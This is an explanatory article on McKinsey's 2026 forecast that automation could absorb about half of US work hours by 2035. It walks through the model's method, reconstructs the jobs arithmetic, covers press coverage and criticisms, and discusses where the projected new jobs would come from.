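# McKinsey's 2026 forecast that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035

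## What did McKinsey publish, and what do its main numbers mean?

On September 29, 2026, the McKinsey Global Institute published *Workforce in motion*, an 82-page forecast of the American labor market to 2035. It examines how AI, other automation and slower trends such as an aging population could shift work from some occupations to others, and what workers would need to follow that work. Its authors are María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin, Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis.

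The institute is the research arm of McKinsey & Company, a management consulting firm that also advises clients on AI. (The author note to *How U.S. companies can fill the skills gap* (2015), by Dobbs, Manyika and Woetzel, then directors of the institute, uses the phrase "the business and research arm".) Catlin directs the institute and is also a senior partner of the firm. Catlin (2026) presented the findings in both roles in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, an opinion piece in the magazine Fortune co-written with Eric Kutcher, McKinsey's chair for North America.

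All the main numbers, including the 36 million lost jobs and the 11 million people moving into new occupations, are projections. In a footnote, Ramírez and colleagues call them "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change." The institute's model produces them from a central set of assumptions, called the base case, and other assumptions would produce different numbers.

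### The headline figures

| Projection for 2035 | Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About half of US work hours | Hours | Present-day work that employers would hand to technology |
| 36 million jobs removed | Full-time equivalents | Fall in employers' demand for labor because of automation |
| About 41 million jobs added | Full-time equivalents | Rise in demand for labor from growth in AI-related industries and the rest of the economy |
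| 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) | People | Workers who may need to move to a different occupation |
| More than 70 percent of workers | People | Workers for whom new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time |

Estrada (2026) led a Fortune newsletter with the hours figure in *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*. Estrada puts the number of jobs added at about 41 million, while Ramírez and colleagues write "more than 40 million" in their opening summary.

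Most of the apparent contradictions in these numbers come from confusing hours with jobs, or jobs with people. In the forecast, machines take over half of all work hours, yet the country ends up with more jobs than before. Demand for 36 million jobs disappears, but only 11 million people have to find a new line of work.

### One billing office

Suppose a water company has ten full-time billing clerks who together work 400 hours a week. The other numbers in this example are round and roughly keep McKinsey's proportions.

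McKinsey uses "automation" to mean any technology, including robots and AI software, that does work which would otherwise take human effort. If software already on the market could in principle do 240 of the clerks' 400 hours, the office's technical automation potential would be 60 percent, even if the company had never bought the software. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, published in November 2025, estimated that already demonstrated technology could in principle automate about 57 percent of US work hours. It presented this figure as a measure of what is technically possible, not a forecast.

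Suppose that by 2035 the company has automated 200 of the 400 hours. Its automation adoption is then 50 percent. The "half" in the 2026 forecast is also an adoption figure, a projection of how much work employers will have automated by a certain date. The previous year's 57 percent is close to it but measures automation potential, which is how much work the technology could do. Adoption also depends on employers, who have to buy the systems, fit them into their work and find them worth the money.

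The effect on the clerks depends on how many of those 200 hours are displaced and how many are augmented. In displaced hours, the technology does the work and the employer needs fewer people for it, as when a customer calls to ask when a payment is due and the software answers. In augmented hours, the technology supports a worker who is still needed. If a customer disputes a bill, for example, the software pulls up two years of meter readings and drafts a reply, while a clerk decides whether to give a refund and talks to the customer. Estrada's headline uses "absorb" for the whole half, but the verb suits displaced hours better than augmented ones.

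Whether McKinsey expects automation to replace people or help them depends on the task. Gioino's *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* (2026) reports that the firm expects replacement mostly in tasks that are standardized, easy to check and low-stakes when they go wrong. Its example is a routine billing question, as opposed to a change in a patient's medication dose. Estrada reports that McKinsey thinks AI is more likely to help people than replace them in management and law, where work depends on judgment, coordination and accountability. (Gioino's article covers a follow-up report from a sister body, the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility. EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026) gives that report's title as *Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI* and its date as November 19, while Gioino gives November 20.)

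Ramírez and colleagues cite the electronic spreadsheet as a precedent. From the late 1970s, it did in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants remained, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their profession to grow faster than average over the next decade. This is a single, well-chosen case, but it shows the same technology displacing one occupation and augmenting a related one.

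In the billing office, suppose that 80 of the 200 automated hours are displaced and 120 are augmented. Eighty hours a week is the work of two full-time clerks, so the company's labor demand, the number of full-time-equivalent workers it needs, falls from ten to eight. The company needs a fifth fewer clerks even though software has taken on half the hours. Estrada makes the same point about office and administrative support, where automation could take on roughly 80 percent of current hours without eliminating 80 percent of the jobs.

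### From jobs to people

Labor demand can also fall without layoffs. The water company could dismiss two clerks, leave two positions unfilled as people retire, or cut all ten clerks from 40 hours a week to 32. Each option is a reduction of two full-time equivalents. The 36 million is the sum of such reductions across the economy, not a forecast that 36 million people will be laid off. Ramírez and colleagues equate 11 million workers with about 7 percent of current employees, which implies a total of roughly 157 million, so 36 million is equivalent to somewhat less than a quarter of current jobs, not half.

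Meanwhile, demand grows for other reasons. If the town expands and the water company needs one more clerk to serve the new households, its demand rises from eight clerks to nine. A national tally would count two jobs removed and one added. Counting this way, Ramírez and colleagues forecast 36 million jobs removed and about 41 million added, so they expect about five million more jobs in 2035 than today. They also expect fewer workers to fill them, because the population is aging. They therefore write, "The next decade's challenge is mobility, not scarcity" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*).

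Mobility is the problem because the jobs gained and the jobs lost are in different kinds of work. In the forecast, office support, retail and transportation shrink, while healthcare, construction and management grow. A billing clerk who isn't trained as a nurse can't fill a nursing vacancy. The economy can therefore gain five million jobs on balance while 11 million people still need to move into other kinds of work.

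It remains to explain why the 11 million is so much smaller than the 36 million. Ramírez and colleagues note that much of the shift would occur within occupations, as in the billing office, where a newly needed clerk partly makes up for the two no longer needed. After that offset the office is one clerk over. Even this clerk may not have to change occupation. If a hospital across town is hiring billing clerks, the clerk changes employer and goes on doing the same job. If the clerk becomes a medical secretary, that is a new occupation within the same occupational group, office and administrative support. If the clerk becomes a home health aide, it is a new occupation in a different group. McKinsey's term for someone who makes either of the last two moves after demand has fallen in the old occupation is a transitioning worker, and the 11 million are workers of this kind. (The occupational groups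 are the broad families into which the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts occupations. There are 23, and McKinsey leaves out the military one.)

The range of 6 to 16 million comes from varying how fast employers adopt automation and how strongly adoption reduces their demand for labor. It shows how much the estimate depends on those two assumptions. It is not a statistical margin of error, and the actual outcome could fall outside it.

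The last figure applies to the clerks who stay. They have lost some of their old tasks and gained new ones, such as checking the software's answers or taking over the cases it cannot settle. Once new tasks fill more than 15 percent of a clerk's time, which is six hours in a 40-hour week, that clerk is among the more than 70 percent of workers whose jobs would need what Ramírez and colleagues call "some level of reinvention". This threshold is fairly low, and a worker can pass it while keeping the same title, desk and employer, so 70 percent of workers can face change while 7 percent leave their occupation.

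A pathway is a possible move from one occupation to another. Ramírez and colleagues grade each pathway by whether the new occupation needs people, how many of its skills the worker already has, whether the worker's pay would fall, and how long it takes to get any legally required credential. A direct pathway involves little retraining and no loss of income. A winding pathway requires more new skills or a pay cut, and an unpaved one involves large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials. Skill overlap is the share of the required skills that a worker already has, so a billing clerk with six of the ten skills that a medical secretary needs has an overlap of 60 percent. A credential is a degree, license, certificate or other qualification, whether the law requires it or employers merely prefer it. Ramírez and colleagues compare pay by wage quintile, which is one of five equal groups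 of jobs ranked from the worst paid to the best paid.

### How the press reported it

On the day of release, news outlets mostly led with the 11 million. Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, wrote for the news site Semafor that these workers may need to change jobs "because of AI displacement". The broadcaster Scripps News published Broderick's (2026) *AI could force 11 million Americans into new careers by 2035*, and its *Interactive* (2026) used the milder "could push" the same afternoon. "Careers" is a fair popular word for occupations. "Change jobs" is less precise, since a clerk who moves to another firm's billing office has also changed jobs, although Ramírez and colleagues write of a transition "to new jobs" in their summary. The larger mistake is to name AI as the only cause of the 11 million, because McKinsey's automation includes robots and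 its model also has occupations growing and shrinking for reasons that have little to do with technology.

Within two weeks, Fortune's headlines were much more optimistic. Gioino's October headline was that AI "will create more jobs than it kills", and the headline on Catlin's opinion piece also credited AI with creating the jobs. But Ramírez and colleagues attribute the added jobs to growth "in the AI value chain and the broader economy", which includes caring for an aging population and repairing infrastructure. The articles themselves are more careful than their headlines. Gioino attributes the new jobs to "growth elsewhere", and Catlin writes only that the economy will have more jobs in 2035 than today. Even so, a reader who saw one headline in September and another in October could easily have thought they were about competing forecasts.

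Estrada wrote that roughly 770,000 workers a year may need to change occupations, which adds up to 7.7 million over ten years, well short of 11 million. According to Gioino's October article, however, the 770,000 are only those who would have to leave their occupational group for an entirely different field, such as retail workers going into healthcare. The rest of the 11 million would find a new occupation closer to their old one.

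Estrada's headline has "half of U.S. work hours", and the newsletter's first line has "more than half". The November follow-up allows a rough check. According to Gioino's report on it, automation could reduce current work hours by an average of 21 percent by 2035, and between 36 and 41 percent of automated hours would be displaced, depending on the workers' racial group. If the 21 percent are the displaced hours, as the wording suggests, automated hours make up between 51 and 58 percent of all hours. "More than half" is therefore more exact, and "about half" is a fair rounding.

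## How did McKinsey arrive at half of all work hours?

McKinsey's analysts first estimate the technical potential for automation, then its adoption by a given year. The institute has used this approach since Manyika, Chui and colleagues published *A future that works* (2017), and has revised it several times. The steps below come from the reports of 2017 to 2025 and their technical appendices, not from the 2026 model. The 2026 forecast probably has the same basic design, since it uses the same vocabulary and two of its authors, Ramírez and Castresana, also co-wrote the 2025 report. Its ratings and assumptions may be newer.

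### Splitting jobs into activities

McKinsey starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. In *Agents, robots, and us*, it combined O*NET with Bureau of Labor Statistics data to break about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 work activities. An occupation typically has 20 or 30 activities, as McKinsey explained when it presented the 2023 version. Many activities are shared by several occupations, such as entering data into records, which both nurses and billing clerks do.

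The analysts list the human capabilities that each activity requires. The technical appendix to McKinsey's *A new future of work* (2024), which summarizes the 2023 method, lists 18 capabilities, including fine motor skills, navigation, logical reasoning, understanding language and sensing other people's emotions. Manyika and colleagues also distinguished between activities that need a capability at a below-median human level, at about the median, and at the level of the top quarter of people. For example, reading a disputed contract takes more language understanding than reading the total on an invoice.

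Experts then judge what level technology has reached in each capability. If it is good enough in every capability that an activity needs, the activity counts as automatable, and so do the hours people spend on it. The rest is addition. In its simplest form, the technical automation potential of an occupation is

P = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + hₙxₙ

where each h is the share of working time that one activity takes up, and x is 1 if technology can do that activity and 0 if it cannot. The national figure is the average of P across occupations, weighted by employment.

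The table applies these steps to an administrative assistant with a 40-hour week. Catlin used this occupation as an example in Fortune, but the activities, hours and ratings here are illustrative and do not come from McKinsey.

| Activity (illustrative) | Hours a week | Most demanding capability | Can technology do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and minutes | 12 | Producing language | Yes |
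| Arranging meetings and travel | 10 | Planning | Yes |
| Keeping and looking up records | 8 | Retrieving information | Yes |
| Dealing with visitors and upset callers | 6 | Reading emotions | No |
| Preparing rooms and sorting mail | 4 | Fine motor skills | No |

Technology could do 30 of the assistant's 40 hours of work, so the job's automation potential is 75 percent. If the experts decided next year that software could also handle visitors and upset callers, that figure would rise to 90 percent, even though the assistant's work had not changed.

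The analysts judge what an activity requires by how people do it now. That can make the estimate too low, because machines often do a job differently. An electronic toll system, for example, reads a tag on the windshield and doesn't need the eyes and hands that a toll collector uses.

### The 57 percent estimate

In November 2025, this procedure gave a technical automation potential of 57 percent of US work hours. McKinsey attributed 44 percentage points to "agents" and 13 to "robots". It defines an agent as any machine that does nonphysical work, whether or not it uses AI, and a robot as any machine that does physical work, including self-driving vehicles and drones.

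| Share of all US work hours | Automatable | Not automatable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities that need no physical capabilities | 44% (agents) | 21% | 65% |
| Activities that need physical capabilities | 13% (robots) | 22% | 35% |
| All activities | 57% | 43% | 100% |

Software could therefore do about two-thirds of the nonphysical hours, while robots could do little more than a third of the physical ones. The share that could be automated varies widely by occupation. About 30 percent of workers, including accountants, software developers and lawyers, are in occupations where agents could do most of the work. Another 34 percent, including registered nurses and firefighters, are in occupations where people would still do most of it.

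The estimate covers "currently demonstrated technologies", including some that exist only in a laboratory. A robot that has folded laundry in a research demonstration could count, even if no hotel can buy one yet. The estimate excludes unpaid work such as housework and is based on today's mix of tasks.

The 57 percent figure is also the cautious end of a range. In the notes to its charts, McKinsey calls it the "late scenario of expert estimates" and gives 65 percent for the early scenario. McKinsey also used the late scenario in its European companion report. The estimate covers what technology can already do, so the two scenarios probably exist because experts disagree about whether technology has reached a given level of, say, logical reasoning.

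In 2023 McKinsey put the potential for automation at 60 to 70 percent of working time, which is higher than the later figure of 57 percent. Much of the difference seems to come from the scenario and region McKinsey chose for its headline figures, not from a decline in the technology. The endnotes of the 2025 report give the same 60 to 70 percent as the early scenario for the whole world.

McKinsey thought software still lacked the ability to interpret intention and emotion, as a teacher does when reading a student's expression. Roughly a third of nonphysical work hours draw on these kinds of social and emotional skills. Robots still needed finer motor control, for example to grasp delicate objects or handle surgical instruments, and better awareness of their surroundings.

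McKinsey added that, to match people entirely, machines would also have to adapt to new contexts, coordinate reliably at scale, exercise moral judgment and take responsibility for outcomes. Better technology may not be enough to meet the last requirement, because whether a machine can take responsibility for a medical decision, for example, depends at least as much on law and custom as on engineering.

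### From potential to adoption

Before an employer can use a capability, someone has to turn it into a working product, often by combining several technologies, and then fit that product into the employer's existing systems. The model therefore adds a delay, which varies by technology. Manyika and colleagues based these delays on how long comparable products had taken to develop.

The product also has to be worth its price compared with the wages it would save. According to McKinsey, an advanced, safe humanoid robot, for example, cost $150,000 to $500,000 in 2025, and most could work for only two to four hours per charge. Large-scale adoption would require a price of roughly $20,000 to $50,000. If a robot bought at 2025 prices lasted five years, it would cost $30,000 to $100,000 a year before maintenance and supervision. The occupations in which robots could do most of the work pay about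 $42,000 a year on average. Software usually becomes worth its price sooner, especially in well-paid office work.

Even a cheap, finished product spreads slowly. Staff have to learn to use it, managers have to reorganize work around it, and regulators or customers may object. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread. Cloud computing has been sold since the mid-2000s, yet about four in five companies had not moved most of their applications to it by 2023, according to McKinsey.

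To represent this slow spread, McKinsey uses the Bass diffusion model, a formula that forecasters often apply to sales of new products. The 2024 appendix by McKinsey gives it as

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. The left side is the rate at which firms that have not yet adopted do so. On the right, p is the part of that rate that comes from firms acting on their own initiative, and qF(t) is the part that comes from firms copying others. As more firms adopt, more of the rest follow, until few are left. Plotted over time, F(t) is S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end.

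McKinsey chose values of p and q that fit the history of several earlier technologies, and kept a fast curve and a slow one. Adoption reaches 50 percent after about five years on the fast curve and about 16 years on the slow one. Manyika and colleagues had used the same two timings in 2017, before ChatGPT was released.

On a slide comparing the 2017 estimates with later ones, McKinsey defined the early scenario as "aggressive" on technical potential, integration time, economic feasibility and the rate of diffusion. The late scenario sets all four for later adoption. The two scenarios are therefore extremes, and the slide's time axis runs to 2100 to fit them both. McKinsey has used the midpoint scenario for many of its headline numbers.

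The scenarios can differ widely for the administrative assistant, whose numbers are again illustrative. In an early scenario, the right software is already on sale in 2026 and costs less than the assistant's time. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.58, which reproduce the fast curve's five years, adoption reaches about 92 percent in the nine years to 2035. The average employer has then automated almost 28 of the 30 automatable hours, or 69 percent of the week.

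In a late scenario, the software becomes worth buying only in 2029 and then spreads along the slow curve, with p = 0.005 and q = 0.24. By 2035 adoption would reach about 6 percent, and employers would have automated less than two hours of the work week. Halfway between the two scenarios, they would have automated about 15 hours, or 37 percent of the week.

### What half by 2035 requires

The assistant's midpoint is only about half of the potential, while the national forecast is much closer to the potential. If technology could still do only 57 percent of work hours in 2035, employers would have to automate nearly nine-tenths of those hours to reach half of the total. With the early estimate of 65 percent, they would have to automate about three-quarters. The fast curve allows adoption this high within nine years, but the slow one falls far short.

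More probably, the 2026 model lets the potential itself rise. Earlier versions did this by including scenarios for when technology would reach each level of each capability. If the potential reached 80 percent by 2035, for example, employers would need to adopt a little over three-fifths of it. The figure that Catlin gives for office and administrative support, where automation could take on 80 percent of hours, also suggests that the model expects both better technology and rapid adoption. (The figure may be closer to a measure of potential, however. Estrada describes these hours as "potentially automated by 2035".)

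In its 2025 report, McKinsey estimated that automation could generate $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030 in the midpoint scenario, based on employment, pay and expected adoption multiplied together for each occupation. The report's pay figures imply an average of about $68,000 per worker. With the 157 million workers implied by the 2026 report, total pay comes to around $10.7 trillion, so the midpoint scenario had employers automating work worth about 27 percent of pay by 2030. Reaching half of all hours by 2035 would mean nearly doubling that share in five years. Pay and hours are not quite the same measure, but they are close enough to show that the forecast puts the steep part of the S-curve in the early 2030s.

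The 2026 edition also extends the forecast to 2035, from 2030 in the previous two, and projects the total number of jobs. In 2024 McKinsey wrote that its analysis did not seek to predict overall employment, and in 2025 it again left the question aside. Ramírez and colleagues also treat converting automated hours into lost jobs as a separate step with its own assumptions.

### Weak points and criticism

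The model's results depend on the expert ratings. The early and late estimates for 2025 differ by eight percentage points, roughly the work of 12 million Americans, because they rest on different judgments about technology that already exists. A change in one capability can also shift the total substantially. *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) raised McKinsey's estimate from about half of working time to the 60 to 70 percent mentioned above. McKinsey attributed the increase largely to better understanding of natural language, which is needed for activities that take up a quarter of all work time.

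The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has also found such ratings difficult. For *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, it asked panels of specialists to judge whether AI and robots could pass various tests. The specialists disagreed about some of the practical tasks and reported trouble understanding and rating the questions. In July 2022 the OECD asked 12 experts to rate AI on 13 tasks from real occupations, partly to learn why such ratings are hard. Panels of this size can't settle small differences. Ratings also go out of date, as McKinsey acknowledges, and AI has advanced a good deal since November 2025. For nonphysical work, the 57 percent is now more likely to be too low than too high.

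Economists have long disagreed about whether to assess automation risk by occupation or by the tasks individual workers do. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations and concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. Using survey data on individual workers' tasks, they put the US figure at 9 percent. Frey and Osborne replied that this method let workers' characteristics, such as education, affect the result, even though these do not change what a machine can do.

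McKinsey's method avoids part of this dispute because it doesn't require classifying any occupation as entirely automatable or entirely safe. But O*NET gives only one description per occupation, so an assistant in a two-person law firm and one in a large hospital get the same list of activities, even if the law firm assistant spends half the day with distressed clients.

Adding up activities is also a problem when they depend on one another. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb consider work in which a mistake at one step lowers the value of all the others. If a process has ten steps and software does each correctly 95 percent of the time, the whole process is right only about 60 percent of the time. Someone has to find the errors, and the hours spent on that do not appear in a sum of automatable activities. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up tasks overstates how many workers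 automation displaces. Their argument does not always imply less automation, because when steps depend on one another, it can be profitable to automate none of them for years and then all of them at once.

McKinsey partly accepted this point in 2025. Its report examined workflows as well as single activities, and found that the biggest gains came from redesigning the whole workflow. But the 57 percent figure is still calculated by adding up activities. If the assistant's software drafts a letter in seconds but the assistant needs 20 minutes to check it against the file, the model may count the full drafting time as automatable.

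Another common criticism is that potential is a poor guide to what employers will find worth buying. Svanberg and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) for computer vision, which lets software interpret images. They found that, at the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks. McKinsey's answer is that potential was never meant as a forecast, and that the adoption stage takes costs into account. That is a fair reply for the 2026 figure of half, which estimates adoption. But the forecast therefore depends on assumptions about future prices, and software prices can fall much faster than robot prices.

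The choice of adoption curve probably matters most. With the illustrative values used for the assistant, adoption after nine years reaches 92 percent on the fast curve and 14 percent on the slow one. With the same technical potential, the labor market could therefore be transformed by 2035, or most firms could have barely started to automate. McKinsey fitted both curves to past technologies, but there is no way to tell from that history which one AI will follow.

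Adoption may be fairly fast because firms can install much of the software on computers they already own. By McKinsey's count, only about 10 percent of US occupations require a skill by law, so regulation should slow adoption less in the rest. The history of cloud software suggests a slower pace. Firms could also reach it over an ordinary internet connection, but most took more than 15 years to move the bulk of their applications.

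## Why would automating half the hours remove only about a fifth of labor demand?

If employers automate half of today's work hours by 2035, as McKinsey forecasts they could, they would need fewer people for only some of those hours. In the base case, a little under two-fifths of the automated hours are displaced, or about a fifth of all work hours. The two-fifths figure is a judgment about what employers will do with the time they save, and much of the forecast depends on it.

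### Displaced or augmented

The same software can displace hours in one office and augment them in another, depending on what happens to the time it frees. When it writes a billing clerk's letters, the hours saved count as displaced if the company then cuts a position, and as augmented if the clerk spends them on a backlog of disputed bills.

McKinsey expects displacement mainly where work is standardized, easy to check and low-stakes when wrong, and it illustrates this by contrasting a billing question with a change in a patient's medication dose. Thousands of customers ask why this month's bill is higher, and the answer is in the meter record. A customer who gets a wrong answer can call again and receive a credit, so the company can let software answer alone. The right dose may depend on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and a mistake can be fatal but may not show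 for days. Software can look up the drug interactions and calculate the dose, but the hospital will still want a clinician to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

Many tasks meet only some of the criteria. Payroll is standardized and fairly easy to check, but an error can leave a thousand people unpaid. Writing a slogan for a bakery is low-stakes, but there is no correct answer to check it against. Any estimate of the displaced share depends on how tasks like these are classified.

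A task that software only augments in 2026 could be displaced by 2035, even if the task itself stays the same, because more reliable software needs less checking and better automatic tests make the remaining checks easier. Laws that require a licensed person to sign would slow this shift, but most office work has no such protection. For work done on a computer, McKinsey's displaced share is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

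### The arithmetic, reconstructed

The main numbers fit together as follows:

jobs removed = jobs today × share of hours automated × share of automated hours displaced

170 million × 0.55 × 0.38 ≈ 36 million

This calculation is reconstructed from published figures and is not McKinsey's own, and some of the inputs are more reliable than others. The 36 million figure comes directly from Ramírez and colleagues. Multiplying the two percentages gives 21 percent, the share of current work hours that automation could remove, which EconoTimes attributes to the September report.

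The 38 percent is an average of the displaced shares for four racial groups in McKinsey's November follow-up, weighted by each group's share of the workforce. The 55 percent is 21 divided by 38, so it doesn't independently confirm the other two figures.

The 36 million jobs are 21 percent of about 171 million, which is close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of roughly 170 million US jobs, including self-employment. McKinsey's figures for transitioning workers imply a smaller base of 157 million employees, and a 21 percent fall from that base would remove 33 million jobs. Rounding could explain most of the gap, and a count of employees may also leave out the self-employed. The 170 million also includes part-time jobs, while Ramírez and colleagues define labor demand in full-time equivalents. They may have treated every job as one unit.

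The next table keeps the 170 million jobs and the 55 percent fixed and changes only the displaced share.

| Share of automated hours displaced | Fall in labor demand | Jobs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.5% | 28 million |
| 38% (close to the base case) | 21% | 36 million |
| 50% | 27.5% | 47 million |
| 100% | 55% | 94 million |

McKinsey's base case is far from the last row, in which every automated hour is a lost hour of employment. Headlines such as NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (2025) encourage readers to assume something like that row, though that article was about the earlier estimate of technical potential.

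Each additional percentage point in the displaced share removes a little over 900,000 jobs. If the share reached about 44 percent, about six points above McKinsey's assumption, and everything else stayed the same, the jobs removed would equal the 41 million that McKinsey expects growth to add. At any higher share, the country would have fewer jobs in 2035 than today.

The formula multiplies the share of hours automated by the displaced share, so an equal percentage change in either would have the same effect on the result. McKinsey could fit its adoption curves to the history of earlier technologies, but there is no comparable record for the displaced share because no statistical agency counts the hours that employers save with software and then put to another use.

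Errors in the two shares could also compound, because better AI would probably lead employers to automate more hours and keep fewer people to oversee the automated work. If 65 percent of hours were automated and half of those were displaced, about 55 million jobs would be lost. If 45 percent were automated and 30 percent of those were displaced, the loss would be about 23 million. This helps explain why McKinsey's range of 6 to 16 million transitioning workers is so wide.

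### Office work, law and the mailroom

The drop in labor demand varies widely between occupational groups. In office and administrative support, automation could take on about 80 percent of hours, and Catlin writes that this group faces the largest job losses. If employers displaced only 38 percent of those hours, the national average, the group's labor demand would fall by 30 percent. But many office tasks are standardized and easy to check, so the displaced share is probably higher. At 60 percent, demand would fall by 48 percent, and an office of ten billing clerks would keep about five instead of seven.

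The work of a postal mail sorter meets all three criteria. Every letter goes through the same steps, the address shows whether it went to the right place, and a mistake usually delays a letter by a day or two. According to EconoTimes, McKinsey projects that demand for mail sorters and processors will fall by more than half between 2025 and 2035. If employers automated 80 percent of sorters' hours, the figure for office and administrative support as a whole, they would have to displace more than three-fifths of the automated hours to reduce demand that much. The true share may be lower, because people are also sending fewer letters.

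In management and law, McKinsey expects mainly augmentation. *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, its 2023 report, also predicted that generative AI would enhance the work of business and legal professionals without eliminating many of their jobs outright. It expected the largest effects in other fields, including office support and customer service.

The forecast for lawyers depends heavily on this assumption. In 2025 McKinsey rated their technical automation potential as high, so only a low displaced share protects their jobs. Suppose law firms automated 60 percent of their hours. If they displaced 15 percent of those hours, they would need 9 percent fewer people, but at the national average of 38 percent they would need 23 percent fewer. McKinsey justifies something like the lower figure on the grounds that legal work depends on judgment and accountability. This is true of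 advising a client on whether to settle, but less so of a junior lawyer's search through 10,000 emails for a few names, which is standardized and fairly easy to check by sampling.

The split is similar for desk work and manual work. Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Gioino that displacement "doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work". EconoTimes reports that adoption of generative AI more often augments work than replaces it. This is compatible with Pinder's statement because, with an overall displaced share of 38 percent, augmentation can be the more common result in both kinds of work. Physical work differs more in timing, because robots require capital and infrastructure that software doesn't.

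### When cheaper work keeps people employed

For every 100 hours Americans now work, machines would take over about 55 and leave 45. Yet in McKinsey's base case, employers would still want about 79 hours of human labor. They would therefore have to find a use for about 34 of the 55 freed hours, more than two-fifths of their remaining workers' time.

Estrada lists several possible uses for the time saved, including better customer service, new ideas, growth and more complex work. Some of the time would also go into checking what the AI produces. Gans and Goldfarb describe how a worker who no longer has to do some steps can spend longer on the others and do them better. But a company can also decide it already has enough service and ideas, and cut its staff.

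Competition and prices influence that decision. If automation makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the extra sales may keep the staff busy. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In a simple model where ε is constant,

new employment ÷ old employment = m × p^(−ε)

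Here m is the labor needed per unit of output after automation, as a fraction of what it was before, and p is the new price as a fraction of the old one.

Suppose software that costs almost nothing halves the labor an accounting firm needs for each financial report, so m is 0.5. If labor was 60 percent of the firm's costs, the cost of a report falls by 30 percent. If the firm passes all of this saving on to its clients, p is 0.7.

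| Price elasticity of demand | Change in reports sold | Staff needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | 60% |
| 1 | +43% | 71% |
| 2 | +104% | 102% |

To keep all its workers, the firm has to sell twice as many reports, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9. If it takes some of the savings as profit, or if the software is expensive, the price falls by less and demand has to be even more elastic.

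In McKinsey's spreadsheet example, demand for accountants held up. Once a forecast took seconds to recalculate, a manager could ask what would happen if sales fell by 5 or 10 percent, and someone had to choose the assumptions and interpret the results. Ramírez and colleagues write that as calculation became easier, "judgment and expertise became more valuable". Spreadsheets are only part of the reason, since complicated tax and reporting rules also keep accountants in work.

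Farming is a counterexample. Richard Florida, an urbanist and the author of *The Rise of the Creative Class*, reminded Gioino that most people once worked in agriculture and that about 1 percent of the workforce does now. Machines, fertilizer and better seeds made food much cheaper to produce, but people don't eat twice as much when food costs half as much. Over the long run, farm output grew while the number of farmworkers collapsed. Florida's point was that economies have been through such shifts before. They have, but most of the new jobs were outside farming.

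The accounting clerks who lost their work to the spreadsheet show that strong demand is not always enough either. As calculation became cheaper, companies ran far more sums than clerks could have done by hand, but software does nearly all of the extra ones. In the formula, m had fallen almost to zero, so no realistic growth in sales could have saved the clerks' jobs. Workers keep their jobs only if customers want much more of the product and each additional unit still requires human work. Accountants met both conditions, while farming lost jobs because demand for food did not grow enough.

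McKinsey's three criteria mainly concern the second condition. They help predict whether software can do a task without a person, but give little indication of whether customers will want more of the service. An aging population needs more treatment, so demand for healthcare may well be strong enough to fill the time that software saves. Many people and small businesses go without legal advice because of the price, so cheaper lawyers could find new clients, although large clients might prefer to pay for fewer hours.

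Auditing is harder to fit into the scheme. It depends on judgment, and mistakes can be expensive, so by McKinsey's criteria much of its automation should be augmentation. But a company that has to publish audited accounts needs only one audit a year. If software halves the hours an audit takes, the company will not order a second one, and the audit firm will need fewer auditors unless it can sell something else.

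## Where would 41 million new jobs come from?

Ramírez and colleagues trace the added demand for labor to four sources. In what they call the "human economy", an older and richer population would want more care and other personal services. Construction and repair would grow in the "physical economy", and making and running AI would grow in the "tech economy". The fourth source is occupations that AI would create and that nobody can name yet.

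Their opening summary gives a single total for all four. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, covers the same decade and gives an idea of the proportions. But the Bureau's figures are net changes, after any savings from technology, while McKinsey's 41 million is the demand added before subtracting the 36 million jobs that automation removes. If a hospital needs five more nurses because its patients are older, and software saves the work of two, McKinsey counts five jobs added and two removed, while the Bureau counts three added.

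Earlier editions of the forecast listed similar sources of new jobs. McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (2017) included rising incomes, health care for older people, investment in technology, infrastructure and energy, and paid services that replace unpaid work such as childcare. The 2024 edition also included online shopping and the effort to reach net-zero emissions. The 2017 model estimated how much more people, companies and governments would spend on each item, and how many workers it would take to supply it. The 2026 model probably works much the same way.

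### Care and other services

Health care is the most dependable part of the 41 million. Almost everyone who will be over 75 in the United States in 2035 already lives there, and older people need more treatment and more help at home. The Bureau projects 2.2 million more jobs in private health care and social assistance, about 37 percent of all the jobs it expects the economy to add. It attributes part of this growth to the spread of chronic conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes. Services for the elderly and people with disabilities would add 625,400 jobs, the most of any detailed industry.

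But a need for care creates jobs only when someone pays for it. Public programs pay for much of the care that older Americans receive, so a cut in Medicaid could lead agencies to lay off aides even while people are waiting for care.

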